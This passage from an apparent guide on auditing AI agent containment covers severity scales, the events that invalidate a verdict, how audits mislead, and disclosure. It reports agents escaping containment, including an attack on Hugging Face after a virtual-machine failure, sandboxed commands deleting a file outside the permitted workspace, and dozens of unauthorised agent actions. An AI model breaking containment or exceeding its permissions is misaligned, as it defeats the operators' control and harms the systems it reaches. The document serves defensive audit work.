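| Deadline | The network team must restrict rule 31 and add an alert before the next reduced-safeguard run. The auditor will then repeat the test. By November 17, the operator must check all traffic that rule 31 has allowed since May 6. |
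| Result | Other than satisfied. |

The auditor can't issue the verdict the operator wanted until someone fixes the rule. The statement that an agent must defeat two components may still be true, but the statement about approved destinations is false.

Recording the exception prevents an argument about whether the operator had already accepted this risk. The operator had accepted traffic to one company, but the firewall allowed traffic to any address. If the operator wants to keep the broader access, someone has to approve it explicitly, and the auditor should report that decision alongside the finding.

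The federal agencies leave severity scales to each organisation, so the auditor has to publish the one used. A simple scale could combine how many components an agent must defeat with whether anyone would notice:

- **Critical:** the agent can already reach the outside. Staff stop the runs immediately.
- **High:** one component stands in the way, or several do but nobody would receive an alert. Staff fix the fault before the next run.
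- **Medium:** at least two components stand in the way, and an alert works. Staff fix the fault by an agreed date.
- **Low:** a record is missing, but tests show that the control works.

The deadline for fixing a serious finding should depend on when the next run starts, because a 30-day deadline would leave the route open for every run in that month.

### What ends a verdict

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, recommends that auditors state when they will repeat the work and what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model or changes to the system's components. In a containment audit, different events invalidate different parts of the verdict.

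| Event | What the operator can no longer rely on | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a service or its network rules | Any route through that service | The map and the connection tests |
| A vendor adds or replaces a component | Any protection credited to that component, until the vendor shows its settings | The vendor's part of the map, and tests from the new component |
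| Evaluators use a more capable model | Earlier failed attempts to break out | Supervised break-out attempts with the new model |
| A near-miss occurs | The layer that failed, and any layer with the same weakness | Tests of the remaining layers, and a search for earlier cases |
| Someone publishes a serious flaw in the isolation software | The barrier between the sandbox and its host | Version checks, after the operator installs the fix |
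| The expiry date passes | The whole verdict | A new audit |

Near-misses are easy to overlook because containment appears to have worked. At OpenAI, the virtual machine failed on July 9, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A verdict that relied on both the virtual machine and the network controls should have been withdrawn that day.

The expiry date covers changes that nobody notices, including an agent finding a new flaw in software that hasn't changed. No evidence supports a particular interval. A month is a reasonable starting point for a busy cyber evaluation, as long as connection tests still run every time.

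Run records make it easy to enforce most of a verdict's conditions. Before each run, the harness can compare the current build, network rules and model with those in the verdict, and block the run if any differ. This check can't detect a near-miss, so the people handling alerts need the authority to suspend the verdict.

### How an audit can mislead

An audit can also be wrong when every number in it is accurate. *Six results from building agent containment* describes a mechanism built to add up an agent's risky actions across sessions, so that the agent couldn't stay under a limit by spreading them out. All 24 tests passed, but a probe written to defeat the mechanism revealed that it could never have triggered. An auditor should therefore ask for at least one record of each control refusing something in the real environment.

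A log of refusals can mislead too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of 94 commands that an agent's controls should have denied. The researchers had to fix four defects in the test equipment before they could trust the runs, and only 66 commands gave a usable result for the sandbox. The sandbox refused 61 of these, but the other five took effect, including one that deleted a decoy file outside the agent's permitted workspace. The system reported success and recorded no denial, so the log of refusals would have shown the 61 refused commands and none of the five failures.

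The agent itself refused to run another five commands. The researchers left these out of the sandbox's results because counting them would have credited the sandbox for the agent's refusals. Auditors should likewise report how many tests they attempted, how many reached the control and how many were inconclusive.

Repairs to a test can introduce new errors. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They had altered questions and measured whether a model's score changed. For two benchmarks, one type of alteration never reached the program that calculated the score. While repairing faults of this kind, they introduced another that reduced some measured changes to exactly zero, and noticed it only by inspecting the raw output. Readers of the final numbers could have mistaken either fault for evidence that the model was stable.

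This was one case study of benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often containment audits go wrong. But a connection test that runs on the wrong machine would give the same kind of false reassurance. After any repair to the test, the auditor should repeat the positive control and check the raw records.

Li and colleagues also set six conditions for treating a result as confirmed. None of their ten results qualified, partly because they had not yet implemented two of the conditions. They labelled each result with the reason it fell short. A containment auditor should likewise be willing to write "no verdict" and explain why, because a client under time pressure may otherwise treat an unfinished audit as a pass.

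### What to publish

Selective reporting can make even a careful audit misleading. For example, an operator could publish a pass for one environment and omit failures in three others. Staufer and colleagues propose *audit cards* to give readers the missing context. A card covers six subjects and sets out the auditor's justifications, assumptions and limitations. The table applies those subjects to containment.

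| Subject | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Their organisation and relevant experience | Names, if publication would put people at risk |
| What they examined | The full claim, its expiry conditions, and how they chose the environments | The detailed network map and internal addresses |
| How they tested it | Criteria, types of test, failures and inconclusive results | Instructions for repeating a break-out |
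| Access and resources | Time spent, systems inspected and requests refused | Credentials and details of unreleased models |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, and who could redact the report | Prices, if readers can see what payment depended on |
| Review | Who checked the work and where to send corrections | Confidential material that the reviewers saw |

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they covered each subject, from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 for access, such as how much they had been able to see, and 0.15 for integrity, such as who had paid them. The scores measure disclosure, so a report could get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed it, and auditors could fill in a card completely even if their audit was poor.

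The auditor should publish each open finding's severity, its deadline and whether the operator met that deadline, even while withholding the technical details until the flaw is repaired. If the flaw is in software that other organisations use, the auditor should give the supplier time to fix it and those organisations time to install the fix before publishing the details.

Published results should also include near-misses, at least as a count. According to The Vanguard USA, the federal agencies ask operators to share near-misses voluntarily with government and, where appropriate, to give the public details of incidents as early as feasible. The results should also define what is being counted. Mitiga's executive says that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by their agents between July and October, while his own count is over 80. Without a common rule for what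 counts as one case, an operator that reports more incidents may just be counting more carefully.
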